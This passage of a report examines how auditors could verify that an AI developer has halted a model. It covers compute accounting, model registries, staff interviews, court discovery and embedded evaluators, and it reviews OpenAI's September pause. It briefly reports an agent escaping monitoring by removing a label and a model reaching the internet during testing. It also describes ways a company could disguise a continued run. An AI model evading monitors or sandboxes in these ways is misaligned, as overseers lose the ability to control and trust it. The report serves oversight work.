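| Its training has stopped | Training logs; computing and power accounts | The company, cloud providers, electricity suppliers | The run continues at another site or under another job name |
| It hasn't returned under another name | A registry of models and their fingerprints | The company or an outside registrar | A little retraining gives the model a new fingerprint |

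### Test results, customers and staff

An auditor who sees one bad result in a report can't tell whether there were worse ones. Companies could number their test runs in sequence, as businesses number invoices, so that a missing run leaves a gap. Evaluators who ran a test have their own copy of the result. Neither measure helps if the company avoids running a test because it expects a bad result.

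The claim about customers is the easiest to check, because anyone can try to buy access to the model. But in April 2026, ordinary customers could not buy access to Mythos Preview even though selected companies were using it. An auditor therefore also needs the company's list of private and government customers, and could compare it with a cloud provider's billing records.

The company holds almost all the evidence of whether it is still using a model internally. Its systems can log each request to the model, but an empty log doesn't prove that nobody used it. In its pilot at Anthropic, for example, METR found that an agent could escape most of the monitoring by removing a label. A company could make its claim to have halted more convincing by revoking everyone's permission to use the model and letting an evaluator try to use it. It could also encrypt the saved copies and give the evaluator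 one of the two keys needed to decrypt them.

### Fingerprints and their limits

A company that wants to keep using a halted model could rename it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a related trick, in which a developer shows evaluators one version of a model and sells another. The developer has a commercial reason to do this if the version that does best in safety tests is less useful to customers.

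One proposal is to give every version of a model an arbitrary ID that identifies it without revealing anything about how it works. The ID is reliable only if the company attaches it honestly, so a registry could pair it with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. An auditor could then compute the hash of the model in use and compare it with the one in the registry.

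If the hashes match, the models are the same. But the auditor learns very little if they differ, because changing one of a model's billions of parameters produces a completely different hash. A company could train a halted model for another minute and truthfully say that the new file isn't in the registry.

The registry would therefore also have to record the saved version from which each version's training started. That record would still miss distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an old one's answers. The new model may have much of the old one's ability without inheriting any of its parameters. Comparing the two models' answers to secret questions might reveal the connection, but models from the same company often resemble each other anyway. Before a halt begins, the company and its auditor need to agree on which models derived from the old one it covers.

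### How to count computing

Training a very large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks, so an auditor who can account for nearly all of a company's chips can rule out a large hidden run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this method, known as compute accounting. It works in six steps:

1. The auditor lists every chip the company owns or rents, using purchase records, cloud contracts and visits to data centers.
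2. The auditor multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period. This gives the total capacity in chip-hours.
3. The company provides a registry of its workloads, stating what each job was for, how many chips it used, and when it started and ended.
4. The auditor adds up the jobs and the idle time and compares the sum with the total capacity. Electricity records provide a cross-check, because a busy chip uses much more power than an idle one.
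5. The auditor picks some jobs and has a data center that both sides trust rerun parts of them, to confirm that the company described them correctly.
6. The auditor works out whether the chip-hours still unexplained would be enough for the forbidden run.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and says it halted a run for 11 days. Its capacity over that time is 26.4 million chip-hours. If the auditor can account for 97% of them, the remaining 792,000 are enough to have run 3,000 chips throughout the halt.

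At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, those chips could have done about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. That is a ninth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about 1% of California's threshold. The auditor could therefore rule out a secret run that reached either figure from scratch in those 11 days. But 3,000 chips might be enough to continue training an existing model, which is often what a halt is meant to stop.

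Proving that a company stopped one particular run is harder still. In the next table, the same company normally uses 25,000 chips for that run. A busy chip uses 1.4 kilowatts and an idle one 0.4, including each chip's share of cooling and other equipment. These figures are invented too.

| What the company does | Customers | The run | Other research | Idle | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 50,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 135 MW |
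| Stops the run and leaves its chips idle | 50,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 110 MW |
| Stops the run and gives its chips to other research | 50,000 | 0 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 135 MW |
| Continues the run and stops other research | 50,000 | 25,000 | 0 | 25,000 | 115 MW |

An auditor who saw only the electricity meter would miss the genuine halt in the third row and might believe the false one in the fourth. To tell them apart, the auditor needs the registry of workloads and has to check that the company filled it in honestly.

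In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold "while we conduct smaller-scale training and evaluations", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The run hadn't started, so holding it back wouldn't have reduced OpenAI's total use of computing.

Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize than earlier kinds of training because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers. Rerunning a job to check it is also harder, because the attempts involve chance and may depend on tools whose output changes.

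The first step may be the weakest, because a company could rent chips through a subsidiary or a foreign supplier. Chip makers and cloud providers could supply their sales records, but only if they cooperate and the auditor knows which companies to ask.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

Much of the basic technology for checking a halt is already in common use. Companies use scheduling software to assign jobs to chips, data centers meter their electricity, and anyone can hash a file. Some AI chips can also produce a signed statement of the software they have loaded. But no leading AI developer has publicly shown a system that combines these records so that an outsider can account for all of the developer's computing.

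*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the methods into two kinds. An inspector can confirm that chips can't take part in a large training run, or can classify enough of the chips' workloads to show that they took no part in one.

One way to check what the chips did is to rerun part of their work in a trusted data center. Researchers have tried versions of this on models far smaller than today's strongest ones. At full scale, somebody would have to build and pay for the data center, and the company would have to let it handle some of the company's most valuable code and data.

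A company could make its chips incapable of a large training run by dividing them into small pods with slow connections between them. Chips that train a model together normally have to keep exchanging gradients, which are used to adjust the model, and slow connections would delay that exchange. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any of the company's code. Dividing the chips would be less effective against reinforcement learning, because separate pods could still generate attempts at a task and send back only the results.

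*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes a more drastic option, chips that can run models but can't train them efficiently. It also lists limits on sales of consumer chips, since someone might use them to train a model outside the monitored data centers. New chip designs wouldn't change the ordinary chips that companies already own.

The most ambitious proposal is to put secure hardware alongside AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes chips that issue receipts for their work. A developer could combine the receipts to show that none of its jobs belonged to a forbidden run, without revealing their details. The receipts could also show that the developer was using the model evaluators had approved, or that automated monitoring was switched on. Proof of monitoring would have been useful at OpenAI, where some monitors weren't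 running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

The hardware would have to resist tampering by an owner who can take it apart in private. Cryptographic proofs could reduce the reliance on hardware once they are fast enough.

A company that already lets evaluators in could let them read its scheduling system and power meters now, without waiting for special chips. Those chips matter more for agreements between countries, or between rivals that would never give each other's inspectors that much access.

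### What staff and courts can add

Interviewing employees is one of the best ways to check a halt, provided the auditor chooses whom to interview. An engineer who restarted a forbidden computing job under a new name could quickly explain what an auditor might not find in a month of reading logs. Interviews are weaker evidence that the company kept to the halt, because most employees know about only a few of its computing jobs.

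OpenAI tells its employees that they have the right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. It has run an anonymous hotline since April 2024, but its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. The January 2026 text of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* promises to protect staff from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith.

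Anonymity may not protect someone who reports a secret training run if only a dozen people knew about it, so legal protection matters more. That protection depends on what the company promised and where it made the promise. Under California's SB 53, a developer violates the law if it breaks a halt commitment in its published framework, so an employee who works on critical safety risks can report it to the attorney general with protection. If the company announced the halt only in a blog post, the employee would probably have to argue that the post was a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

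An employee's disclosure is often most useful as a guide to other evidence. If the employee gives the name and date of a computing job, an investigator can ask for the matching records. The employee may be wrong, for example because the job was a small experiment that the halt allowed.

An executive who signs a sworn statement that the company has halted risks prosecution for a deliberate lie, and so will probably ask more questions before signing than before approving a blog post. The wording has to be narrow, because "We paused frontier training" leaves room for argument about what counts as frontier. A better statement would say that between two specified dates, nobody trained a named model, or any model descended from it, on any chip the company owned or rented. The executive could still sign in good faith and be wrong if staff had misinformed them.

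Court discovery lets each side in a lawsuit demand documents and testimony from the other, so it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. ITPro reports that California, in its suit against OpenAI, accuses the company of an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the case goes ahead, the state could seek internal messages and question staff under oath to support that accusation. A judge would have to decide whether records of the September pause were relevant.

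Discovery can take years, and courts often let companies keep trade secrets out of the public file. Discovery might eventually reveal that a company lied about a halt, but it won't stop a run that is still going or recover logs that nobody kept.

### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 shows how few of these checks outsiders can make now, even though the company was fairly specific about what it was doing. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI stopped the training run in which a model had reached the internet and said it would not resume training "this particular model". It then paused all other training and evaluation of its "most capable models", along with "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed the gap was closed and done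 more security testing.

Even this wording left gaps. OpenAI didn't name the most capable models, and staff could apparently still use them for tasks that involved no tools. The start date of the wider pause is also unclear. OpenAI counts 11 days from the incident on 20 September to 1 October, but it wrote that it had "subsequently" decided to pause the other work. If it decided this on 25 September, the day it published the news, the other work stopped for only six days.

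| Claim | What outsiders could check | What rested on OpenAI's word | What its embedded evaluators could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reported the incident | Possibly the questions that reached the outside chatbot | The rest of the account, and whether there were similar incidents | Monitoring records for some models and runs |
| Customers couldn't use the models | OpenAI's products stayed available, and it hadn't claimed otherwise | Whether any customer had access to the research model | Little |
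| Staff didn't use them with tools | Nothing | All of it | Records of internal use, through Apollo |
| Training stopped | Nothing | All of it, including the dates | Saved versions and records from one large run, through METR |
| The stopped model didn't return | Nothing yet | All of it | A comparison of old and new versions, if OpenAI supplied both |

The incident left some evidence outside OpenAI. After a test question about the capital of France, the model sent 18 more questions to a chatbot run by someone else. The chatbot's operator may have records of them to compare with OpenAI's account. OpenAI also volunteered embarrassing details, such as that the run failed to stop automatically and that staff were confused about whether to stop it. These details make its account of the incident more believable, but they are weaker evidence about the pause that followed.

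The promise not to resume training the model is the hardest to check. According to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI planned to start a new training run with more measures to keep the model from straying from its task. The pause reportedly applied only to internal development, not to ChatGPT or OpenAI's public interface for developers. It is unclear from the report whether the new run would start from a saved version of the old model. If it did, OpenAI could keep its promise literally while continuing to develop much the same model.

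Outsiders also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met its conditions for restarting. The Tribune reports that the company said it had improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. METR and Redwood's summer review couldn't confirm this because, according to Reuters, it covered the monitoring system only as it stood up to and including 21 July.

None of the four embedded assessors signed an agreement with OpenAI until the pause was over, but some of them could still examine evidence of it afterwards. METR, for example, will get saved versions of the model from one large training run. If that run was under way in September and OpenAI normally saved the model several times a day, METR should find a gap in the dates of the saved versions. This would be good evidence about one run, but METR still wouldn't know what OpenAI's other chips were doing.

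Apollo's assessment covers internal deployment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If Apollo gets usage records for late September, it could see whether staff used the most capable models with tools. However, Apollo is mainly assessing whether models tried to undermine their developers.

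Transluce will work unpaid at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it can request more access during the work, and it will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This would help anyone checking a halt, because the public could learn something even from a refusal. But Transluce will be assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, so OpenAI would have a fair reason to refuse a request for its computing records. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which may therefore learn more than the public.

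thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is right that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its commitments. They could take on this job later. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could eventually check whether companies comply with promises about the pace of development.

To check that OpenAI has halted, an outsider would need access that the current agreements don't appear to provide. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view from October that outside experimenters would ideally have an employee's access to code and infrastructure, including training code. Someone checking a halt would also need a list of OpenAI's chips, the scheduling system's records, and a record of which earlier models each new model was built from. OpenAI would have to keep those records from the first hour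 of the halt, because an evaluator who arrives two months later can't recreate them.

### Bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and financial auditors

US bank examiners can question a bank's officers under oath. The same power would work well for AI, because an auditor could ask the head of training whether a run had continued and expect a careful answer. Bank examiners also keep their findings confidential, which can work because the regulators they report to can make a bank change its behavior. Confidentiality would work badly for AI evaluators, who can't order a company to do anything, so a secret finding that a company had not halted as it claimed might have no effect.

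Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a country's declared stocks of nuclear material with what they measure, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Compute accounting applies the same method to chip-hours instead of kilograms. But nuclear work leaves physical traces, so inspectors can wipe a surface in a plant and find particles of enriched uranium long after the work has ended. A chip that spent a month on a forbidden training run looks the same as one that spent it answering customers' questions, so inspectors of AI companies depend much more on records made at the time.

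Financial auditors can check how much money a company has in the bank by asking the bank directly. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after two Philippine banks said they weren't holding €1.9 billion that it had claimed as its own. An auditor checking a halt could likewise write directly to the AI company's cloud providers and electricity suppliers. This works less well for a developer that owns its data centers and generates some of its own power.

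A financial auditor can also ignore errors too small to change an investor's decision. An error of 3% in a company's spending on computing might be that small, but in the example of the 100,000 chips, 3% was 3,000 chips, which could keep training a model that the company had promised to halt.
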